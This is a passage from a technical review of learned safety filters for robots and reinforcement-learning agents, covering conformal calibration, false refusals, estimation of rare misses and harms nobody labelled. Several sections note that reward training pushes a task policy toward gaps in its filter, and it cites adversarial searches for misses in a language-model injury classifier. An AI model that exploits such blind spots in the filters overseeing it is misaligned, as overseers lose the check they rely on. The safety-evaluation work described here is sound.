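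| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter led to far fewer unsafe steps with only slightly more intervention, although the car reached few goals with either kind of filter. However, the table counts steps that the critic classified as unsafe, not collisions. The guarantee has the same limitation, and Huriot and colleagues call it soft.

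Cao and Bansal show how this can fail in a test with a slippery patch. The measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the simulated car sped up. The critic, trained on a world model without slippery ground, gave the car rising safety scores. The filter did not widen its margin, and the car crashed.

Their own filter measures the distance between the latent the world model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter searches within that radius of the next predicted latent for the one with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that worst case. A cap on the radius, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the search away from latents that don't correspond to anything real. The radius starts at the cap and shrinks if the predictions turn out to be accurate, which makes the filter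 less cautious.

The theorem behind this filter gives only a weak bound at the settings used on the real robot arm. With a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The filter did well in hardware tests (480 runs, including those of the filters it was compared with), and this is better evidence for it than the theorem. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres.

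### Guarantees that survive closed-loop use

A bound on individual runs or decisions can still hold in closed-loop use if it covers the worst case or if something limits how far the data can shift. Dixit and colleagues cover the worst case for a walking robot that must avoid furniture. In each calibration room, they find how much they must enlarge the detected outlines to cover every obstacle from every sampled position. Each room contributes one score, so the bound does not depend on the robot's path through a new room. They also tighten the threshold so that the bound holds for 99% of calibration sets.

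In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the permitted level at every setting. A version that averaged over positions exceeded that level every time. The guarantee holds only if nothing in the room moves, new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and the planner is safe when its map is correct.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) accounts for people who react to the robot by recalibrating after each episode and adding a margin for their reaction to the next change of plan. For example, if the latest data support a radius of 1.2 m around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the new plan could shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 m, the next radius is 1.5 m. This method requires a known limit on how strongly people respond to the robot and a first radius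 that is already safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly limits how much a learned model's error can grow between policy updates.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy instead. They start with a policy known to be safe and record how often its actions break a rule. If a new policy would choose some action five times as often, each violation recorded after that action counts five times. The method caps this ratio at a level that keeps the expected rate of violations within the permitted risk, even with limited data. It requires known action probabilities for both policies and an environment that doesn't change. The cap rules out any action the safe policy would never take. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks including medical question answering and molecule design, but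 not on robots.

A filter that relies on camera images, operates around moving people, and monitors a task policy that is still learning may satisfy none of these conditions. Adaptive conformal inference still applies there, but it limits only the long-run average rate of prediction errors, and a single error at the wrong moment can cause an accident.

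## How many safe actions a filter refuses

Conformal calibration limits misses but not false refusals, which have costs of their own.

### What refusals cost

The most visible effect of refusing safe actions is an unfinished task. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drive to the correct one of several buttons while avoiding hazards. With an ordinary safety critic, the car touched no hazards in ten test runs but never reached the button.

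The critic had already hurt the car's performance during training. After about 1,000 episodes, the car almost stopped completing the task, while a car with a better critic kept succeeding at a steady rate. Refusing safe actions also prevents the car from collecting the data that would correct the critic. Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive safe filter available.

Operators may also lose patience and switch the filter off, as people worried would happen with the F-16's ground-collision system. A milder response is to raise the blocking threshold, but this lets more unsafe actions through.

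Cao and Bansal argue that a stalled task is much better than a failure, because a robot that stalls is undamaged and can try again. This is a good reason to accept some false refusals on a robot arm, though not on an aircraft in flight. They note that a run can also stall because the task policy never learned to continue from where the fallback leaves the robot.

### Where false refusals come from

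A filter whose threshold is low enough to catch less obvious hazards also refuses every safe action that scores as high as they do. A pessimistic critic, such as a conservative safety critic, has the same effect even if the threshold is unchanged, because it gives actions higher risk scores.

A filter needs a safety margin to allow for model error, but a wide margin makes it refuse safe actions. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the margin as Lγ/α for a filter that uses a control barrier function in a latent space. L is the most the safety score can change per unit of distance in that space, γ is the largest error in the predicted speed of the latent, and α limits how fast the filter lets the score fall. With L = 2, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the margin is 0.4, and doubling the model's error doubles the margin.

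A filter with a weak fallback treats some recoverable states as unrecoverable. If the braking car's fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter won't let the car come within 50 m of an obstacle at that speed, although full braking would stop it in 25 m. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that simple hand-designed fallbacks typically recover only a small part of the recoverable states. They train a fallback to quickly reach a small region near a resting point, where a simple controller with a safety proof takes over. The filter simulates the whole manoeuvre, so the learned part needs no proof of its own. The trained fallback substantially enlarged the set of allowed states, and the resulting policies had no safety violations in simulated lane-keeping and drone tasks while earning more reward than the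 alternatives. The method requires known equations of motion.

The filter can also evaluate switching to the fallback at a later step. Kim and colleagues prove that such a filter lets the task policy act in every state where a filter that checks only the next step would, and it may do so in other states too.

The last reason a filter refuses safe actions is that its representation merges safe and unsafe states. Suppose a car needs 25 m to stop on a dry road and 40 m on a wet one, but the latent doesn't record whether the road is wet. A filter on this latent has to assume 40 m, so on a dry road it makes the car brake 15 m earlier than necessary. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian call this 15 m difference the fiber defect, where a fiber is the set of states that share a latent. They prove that a second margin can account for the defect if it is finite. They also construct a system in which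 no margin is large enough, because a hidden quantity keeps getting worse without affecting the latent, like brakes that slowly fail unnoticed. In tests on a simulated cart-pole, the second margin showed which encoders allowed a useful guarantee, while the model's error did not.

### The overlap

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for safety, which a robot with cameras usually lacks. Mootz and colleagues therefore propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only logged transitions labelled safe or hazardous. They group similar latents, separately group similar actions, and call each pair of a latent group and an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

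Suppose a log contains 100 safe transitions and ten hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is 40 out of 100. The single hazard in cell B accounts for 30 of those 40.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard in the log. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in it. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in these cells, and a filter that refuses no other cells refuses exactly that share.

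The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With small enough cells, every transition would have its own and the overlap would be zero. The percentage is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution but means little by itself. A trained classifier can also treat transitions in the same cell differently, so the share of safe actions it refuses may be far lower than the overlap.

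### The maze with a movable block

Mootz and colleagues use the overlap to compare three designs in the ball maze from their calibration test. The camera images show the randomly placed block, but the ball's measured position and velocity contain no information about it. An action consists of five pushes on the ball and is a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

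In the first design, the filter uses the planner's own latent, which the researchers trained without safety labels. In the second, they added the prediction of safety labels to the world model's training, so that the planner's model and the filter share a jointly trained latent. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the filter a separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and calibrated it to a permitted miss rate of δ = 0.02. They then ran the planner with each filter:

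| Filter input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Stalled | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Full state | – | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

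The goal-reaching and stall rates are based on the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, while the collision figures cover all 150. The full state includes the block's true position, which a real robot would not have.

With the separate encoder, the filter refused half as many actions, and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The planner also hit walls more often than with the other two latents, so some of the additional actions the filter allowed led to collisions. The planner runs used a different classifier for this encoder, which refuses 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

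The refusal rate is measured on random actions and doesn't reliably predict whether the planner can finish. The full-state filter refused nearly as many safe actions as the filter on the planner's latent, but the planner stalled about a third as often with it, so which safe actions a filter refuses seems to matter as much as how many it refuses.

To test whether each latent retains the block's position, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never distinguished them. The filter on the jointly trained latent distinguished the scenes in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the separate encoder did so in 86%. Training the world model on safety labels therefore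 did little to make its latent retain the block's position, at least in the one training run they tried.

Refusals rise steeply as the permitted miss rate falls:

| Classifier input | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity only | 8.2% | 36.5% | 55.6% | 84.0% |
| Planner's latent | 4.1% | 19.5% | 30.2% | 66.8% |
| Jointly trained latent | 4.2% | 19.6% | 31.8% | 64.3% |
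| Separate safety encoder | 4.4% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 28.0% |
| Full state | 5.0% | 16.3% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

At δ = 0.2, filters on the three latents refuse about the same share of safe actions, because a filter that may miss a fifth of all hazards can miss the ones that are hard to detect. Raising δ from 0.02 to 0.2 for the filter on the planner's latent would remove most of its false refusals but permit ten times as many misses. At δ = 0.002, the calibration formula sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 598 held-out hazards, so the threshold depends on the single hazard that the classifier rates safest.

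These results come from one simulated environment and one world model. They also compare particular trained classifiers, and a better classifier might refuse fewer actions on any of the latents.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues try to reduce conservatism by changing how the critic learns. They argue that a conservative critic tends to raise its cost estimates almost everywhere, which makes dangerous states hard to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones. The task policy then gets little information about which changes would make it safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic is conservative mainly where it is uncertain and where predicted costs are high.

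For each logged action, the method calculates a number u that measures how strongly the critic's parameters depend on that one example. A high u means that few similar examples support the estimate. The strength of the conservative term in the training loss is then

w = log(1 + u) · m

where m is 2 if the action's predicted cost is above average and 1 otherwise. A familiar, cheap action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while an unfamiliar, costly one with u = 9 gets about 4.6.

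A second step reduces the uncertainty. The program takes the examples with the highest u, estimates a cost for each from its nearest neighbours in the log, and moves the critic's predictions slightly towards these estimates. This smooths the predictions where data is sparse, but it could hide a small hazard surrounded by safe examples.

While the agent acts, the critic also works as a filter. If a proposed action's predicted cost is too high, the program tries random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

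The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average reward per episode during training, followed by the average safety cost:

| Task (cost limit) | No safety mechanism | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
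| Car to button, easier (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| Car to button, harder (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Two-legged running (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic earned the most reward in four tasks, usually at a cost close to or below that of the other critics, but it exceeded the cost limit in four of the six. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in violations of about 40%, comes from the easier button task. A conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this reduction is relative to the agent with no safety mechanism. The conservative critic had a lower cost than the new one in that task.

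In ten test runs after training, the car with the new critic reached the button every time in both button tasks. With the conservative critic, it succeeded in 70% of runs in the easier task and 80% in the harder one. However, its average cost in the easier task was 15.9 with the new critic and 7.9 with the conservative one. Both figures varied so much between runs that ten runs are too few to show which critic is safer.

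The researchers also compared the critics' cost estimates with the true costs in the goal task with 20 hazards. The error in estimating how steeply costs change from place to place was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. These results support their explanation of why conservative critics slow learning. But they did not count how many safe actions each critic refused, so higher reward and more finished tasks are only indirect evidence of fewer false refusals.

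### Which refusals better training can remove

In the car tasks, the critics received distance readings to the hazards, which included much of the information needed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. A change in training was enough to make the car finish its task more often.

The scene pairs in the maze show the opposite case. The planner's latent is almost identical in the two scenes of a pair, so a filter that uses it will in practice make one mistake per pair, either a miss or a false refusal, however well its classifier is trained. To catch 98% of the hazards in these pairs, it would have to refuse about 98% of the safe actions too. Making the filter more cautious where the critic is uncertain would not help, because the critic can have plenty of data on that latent.

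Imperfect training also causes some of the refusals in the maze. The full state determines exactly which actions are hazards, so a perfect classifier given that state would refuse no safe actions. The trained one refused 26% of them at δ = 0.02 and 60% at δ = 0.002, all because of imperfect training. The separate encoder did better with only 20 numbers per observation, probably because its training had already separated safe actions from hazards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 30% refusal rate on the planner's latent is due to imperfect training.

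A new encoder can recover information about the block because the block is visible in the camera images. But in the rice-pouring test by Kim and colleagues, the images did not show whether the bottle was empty, so reducing the false refusals required a touch sensor.

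## Measuring rare misses

False refusals are common enough to count in a short test, but misses become harder to count as a filter improves. A test on 600 hazards gives a fair estimate of a 2% miss rate, since it should find about 12 misses. If the rate is one in a million, the same test will almost certainly find none, and it would probably find none for a filter 100 times worse.

How often catastrophes happen depends on how often the task policy proposes a hazard as well as on the miss rate:

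catastrophes per step = hazards proposed per step × miss rate

If a reckless policy proposes a hazard once in 1,000 steps and the filter misses 1% of hazards, a catastrophe happens about once in 100,000 steps. A careful policy that proposes a hazard once in 100,000 steps has the same accident rate with a filter that misses every hazard. A long run without accidents may therefore be due to a careful policy rather than a good filter. This calculation leaves out accidents that happen because the fallback fails.

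### What a clean test proves

Suppose a filter misses each hazard independently with probability p. The chance that it misses none of n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It slightly overstates the upper bound on the failure rate in short tests. *Physical AI* gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, needs about 45 clean episodes to bound a failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence would take 59.

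A filter that catches all 120 hazards in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 2.5%. If the agent proposes a hazard once in 100,000 frames, as the trained Pong agent did, it proposes 1,000 hazards in 100 million frames. At a 2.5% miss rate, the filter would let through an average of 25 catastrophes.

Bounding the miss rate at one in a million requires about 3 million hazards without a miss, and this agent would need 300 billion frames to propose that many. A single miss during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hazards. Testers can get a tighter bound from fewer trials only by adding assumptions.

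### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling runs more tests in dangerous situations, then weights each result by how common the situation is in use divided by how common it is in the test.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 hazards occurs on a wet road, and the filter misses 2% of hazards on wet roads and none on dry roads. The overall miss rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, so finding ten misses by random testing would take about 500,000 hazards. If half of 1,000 test hazards are instead on wet roads, those 500 should produce about ten misses, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate and takes 1,000 tests instead of 500,000.

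The estimate is right on average only if the test includes every situation in which the filter can miss a hazard. Suppose 1 in 10,000 hazards occurs on ice, the filter misses half of those, and the tester leaves ice out. The true miss rate is then 0.00007, but the estimate is still 0.00002, and repeating the test gives much the same result. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example of this problem with three separate failure regions, where methods that adapt to the failures they find can easily overlook the third.

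When a situation is much rarer in the test than in use, a single miss there can have an enormous weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by drawing some tests from the original distribution. If 10% of the tests come from that distribution, every situation is at least a tenth as common in the test as in use, so no weight exceeds 10.

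### Learning where an agent fails

Testers rarely know in advance which situations are dangerous, and a program needs examples of failure to learn to recognize them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) take these examples from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They train a network on this data to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.

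To find a single failure, the program draws many random starts and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling and favours each start in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk, so a start with four times the risk gets twice the extra testing. The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing:

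| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. If a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, the rule of three implies that testers need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The humanoid's whole training took only 300,000 episodes. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36 against each other.

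The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as earlier ones. If the agent fails in a new way, the network may rate the starts that lead to those failures as low risk, and a short test will probably underestimate the failure rate. Replaying the starts that caused failures in training has a similar weakness. It often found failures faster than random testing, but for one humanoid it found none, although the agent could still fall from other starts.

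Choosing tests by a filter's own risk score is a poor way to find the filter's misses. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use one risk model both to decide when a specialist policy takes over a robot and to choose the test scenarios. If the model rates a dangerous scenario as safe, the specialist may not take over, and the tests will seldom include that scenario. They keep a small share of random scenarios, which makes the estimate correct on average but doesn't guarantee that a short test will find the error. Their 50 episodes on a real robot were also weighted so unevenly that they were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones.

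### Accelerated tests of cars and language models

Drivers in the United States average about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so showing that an automated car is as safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) shorten the test by training the surrounding traffic. Most simulated vehicles behave like real drivers, but at selected moments one may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program records how much more likely it made each move and gives the resulting crashes proportionally less weight.

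Few moments in traffic matter for safety, so the researchers removed the rest from the training data. In one experiment they removed 99.3% of the time steps, and training failed when those steps were kept.

Estimating the crash rate to within 30% on a simulated two-lane highway took 190 million drives of 400 m in ordinary traffic, but only 91,000 in the trained traffic. The car crashed in about 1 in 300 drives in the trained traffic and 1 in 6 million in ordinary traffic, but the two estimates agreed after weighting. The researchers then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision in 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

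A test that produces more crashes is not always more accurate. An alternative way of training the traffic steadily raised the number of crashes but underestimated the true crash rate. All these estimates depend on the model of ordinary driving. The tests varied the traffic and road layout but not the weather.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method that chooses the disturbance at each step based on the current state. In four test systems, the method estimated failure probability more accurately than random testing or earlier forms of importance sampling.

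Language-model agents choose their actions partly at random, so they can fail on rare occasions even on the same input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a copy of the model to make the rare event more common. To estimate the event's probability under the original model, the method weights each of the copy's outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For a one-in-a-billion event, random sampling from the original model would need about 100 billion outputs to get a relative standard error of 10%. On the rarest events tested, the new method was on average more than 800 times as efficient, including the computation used to alter the model.

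The estimates are still rough. With 128 outputs from an altered GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The researchers chose simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate the true probabilities. They warn that if the altered copy never produces some important kind of failure, the weights can look well balanced even though the estimate is far too low.

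### Splitting a rare event into stages

A tester can also divide a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose that before a simulated car crashes, the gap to the car ahead always falls below 30 m and then below 10 m. If each of the three steps, including the crash, has a 1% chance once the previous one has happened, the probability of a crash on a given drive is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

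The tester runs 1,000 drives. About ten reach the first stage, and the tester saves the simulator's state when each one does. The next 1,000 runs start from these saved states, and about ten reach the second stage. Another 1,000 runs from there produce about ten crashes. The test takes 3,000 runs in total, whereas random testing would need about 10 million drives to produce ten crashes.

This method, called splitting, requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a measure of progress towards failure (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, 2026). Its efficiency depends strongly on where the tester places the stages (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026).

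A measure of progress toward failure is hard to find for a filter's blind spots. When the Road Runner agent moved to the top right corner, the Blocker probably scored its position as safe until the agent died. If the stages had been based on that score, the tester would have had no reason to restart from that corner. The distance to the Coyote might have worked, but choosing it requires some idea of how the failure happens.

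### Searching for misses

Adversarial search looks for inputs that the filter gets wrong but doesn't estimate how common they are. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used it on a filter for a language model that continues stories. The filter had to block any sentence in which a character is injured. Blocking a sentence did little harm because the model could write another, so the researchers set the filter to block any sentence with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%. It blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

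The first version of the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random test, or 0.08%. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.26%. Contractors then wrote examples of injuries that the filter failed to recognise, and the researchers trained it on these examples and on paraphrases of them. Later contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements.

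| Filter | Misses in the random test | Time to find a miss by hand | Time to find a miss with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The search shows an improvement that the random test could not detect. But the time to find a miss depends on who is searching. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, who used different strategies, found more direct descriptions of injury. The time also doesn't measure how often a miss would occur in ordinary use. Still, search time may be the more useful measure for a filter in front of a policy that is still learning, because training on reward is also a search for gaps in the filter.

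### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A filter that missed no hazards in a test may still have come close, and its near misses can be used to estimate its miss rate. Suppose the filter gives each action a safety score and passes the action if the score is above 10. Among 1,000 test hazards, none scores above 10, but 1 in 10 scores above 4, 1 in 100 above 6 and 1 in 1,000 above 8. The threshold rises by 2 for each tenfold drop in frequency. If this pattern continues, 1 hazard in 10,000 scores above 10, so the estimated miss rate is 0.01%.

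Traffic researchers use the same idea to estimate crash rates from near misses. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that estimated short-term crash risk on city roads from how close vehicles came to colliding.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harmful answers from language models. For each test question, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it never gives one. They transform these probabilities so that the highest should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They then fit the line to the ten highest and extend it. With 900 questions, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 questions. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts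 were too low.

The line continues only if the rarest inputs resemble the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its response to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example with a small model. They show that forecasts are too low when deployment includes a dangerous kind of input too rare to appear in the test.

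To fix this, they train the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, and the worst-case risk also fell. A filter's designer could try the same, but the training data would need to contain the rare kinds of hazard.

Extrapolation can also set the blocking threshold. With N held-out hazards, conformal calibration cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), because it uses only the order of the scores. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, go below this limit by moving the threshold beyond the most extreme hazard in the data. They use the spread of the most extreme scores to decide how far to move it. Their guarantee assumes that scores beyond the data follow a particular family of curves, and they call the analysis an optimistic scenario because some common distributions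 approach these curves too slowly. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) also warns that a threshold fitted this way has no certified error rate.

### Why deployment records mislead

A filter in daily use encounters far more situations than any test, but its log can't show whether a blocked action would have caused a crash. Suppose the log contains 1,000 blocks and ten crashes that followed actions the filter had passed. If every block stopped a real hazard, the filter missed 10 of 1,010 hazards, or about 1%. If only 50 blocks did, it missed 10 of 60, or about 17%. *Physical AI* states that claims about rare events require exposure counts, which for a filter means the number of hazards it faced.

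The task policy also changes. In the race-track example, training made hazards rarer but raised the miss rate from 1% to 100%. Multiplying the new hazard rate by the old miss rate would have underestimated the number of catastrophes by a factor of 100.

The rule of three also assumes that hazards are independent, but misses tend to cluster in blind spots. Suppose a test with no misses contains 3,000 hazards from 30 drives, and the hazards within each drive are nearly identical. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 independent hazards would, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) found such clusters in a simulated wheeled robot that sometimes broke its safety limits. Correcting for them widened the average safety margin from 0.22 m to 0.29 m and reduced violations from 3.0% to 2.7%.

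The rate of labelling errors can be higher than the miss rate. Two people labelled each of the 100,033 sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' random test, and they disagreed on 391. A third person settled these cases, but two people can also agree on a wrong label. If 1 in 1,000 of the sentences labelled harmless contained an injury, the test would include about 98 more injuries. If the filter had passed ten of these, its miss rate would be 0.47% instead of 0.08%. A larger test with the same rate of labelling errors would have the same problem.

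## Catastrophe types nobody labelled

A miss rate counts only the harms that somebody labelled. Suppose a kitchen robot scoops snacks from open bags, and people have labelled its recordings only for spills. If the robot gets a stiffer bag that it has never handled, it may spill food in an unfamiliar way. The classifier could miss this spill, but it has some chance of recognising it because there is still food on the table.

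Suppose the robot scoops peanuts and then, without spilling anything, uses the same scoop to fill a bowl for a guest with a peanut allergy. The people who labelled the recordings only answered whether food had spilled, so they marked every shared scoop as safe. A classifier trained on their labels could recognise all 500 spills in a test set, raise no false alarms on the other 9,500 images, and still allow an action that could kill the guest. Having the same people label more recordings would make this worse, because each shared scoop would add another "safe" label.

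Uncertainty-based detection would not catch this either. The robot has used one scoop for several bags thousands of times, so the state is familiar and an ensemble's predictions agree. The danger depends on the guest's allergy, which no camera image shows. When designers can name a catastrophe but have never recorded one, they can at least write a rule or invent examples, but in this case they don't know that they need to.

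### What a calibrated bound counts

Mootz and colleagues' conformal bound requires new hazards to be exchangeable with the calibration hazards, and it defines a hazard by a given failure set. If that set contains only spills, contaminating a bowl does not count as a hazard, and a filter that allows it still satisfies the bound.

Suppose a filter calibrated to miss 2% of spills later encounters 90 spill hazards and ten contaminations. It misses about two of the spills and all ten contaminations, so its true miss rate is about 12%. Testing on held-out spills would not reveal this. In the ball maze, one filter met its overall bound but accepted 15% of block hazards. The researchers could find that gap because they had labelled block hazards. Calibrating separately for contamination at the 2% level would require at least 49 labelled examples, and there are none because nobody has noticed the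 harm.

### Open-category detection

A log may already contain harms that nobody noticed. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use such a log without labelling those harms. Its motivating example is an insect survey, in which a classifier trained on known species assigns every new species to one of those. Liu and colleagues call examples from unknown categories "aliens".

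The method needs a clean set with no aliens and a mixed set in which a share α of the examples are aliens. An anomaly detector trained on the clean set gives each example a score, which should be higher for more unusual ones. The program then calculates how the aliens score:

F_alien(x) = [F_mixed(x) − (1 − α) · F_clean(x)] / α

Each F(x) is the share of that group with a score of x or less. Suppose α is 10%, and 90% of clean examples and 82% of mixed ones score 5 or less. Ordinary examples make up 90% of the mixed set, so ordinary examples that score 5 or less make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the mixed set. The other 1% that scores 5 or less must be aliens, which is a tenth of all the aliens. An alarm for scores above 5 therefore catches 90% of aliens and flags 10% of ordinary examples, and these rates can be calculated without identifying any aliens.

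With finite data, these shares are only estimates. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability 1 − δ the detection rate is at most ε below its target. It holds if each set contains more than

n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. With a target of 95%, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, guaranteeing 90% detection takes about 315,000 examples per set if α is 10%, and about 35 million if α is 1%. In practice, less data can be enough. In a simulated test with a 98% target and 10,000 examples per set, the method caught 97.5% of aliens when α was 10% and 93.2% when it was 1%. With only 100 examples per set and α at 1%, it caught 71%.

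On six standard datasets, the method flagged 3.6% to 26.9% of ordinary examples. The designer must also know α or an upper limit on it. Overstating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

The hardest assumption for a safety filter to meet is that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. A harm that first appears after deployment breaks this assumption. Liu and colleagues also say that the guarantee doesn't suit adversarial settings. Training a task policy creates a similar problem, because reward pushes the policy towards whatever the filter lets through.

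The method also detects unusual examples, which are not necessarily harmful. If contaminated bowls score like ordinary ones, a threshold that catches 95% of the contaminated bowls also flags about 95% of the ordinary ones, so the filter is useless even though the guarantee still holds.

### Showing the filter what to avoid

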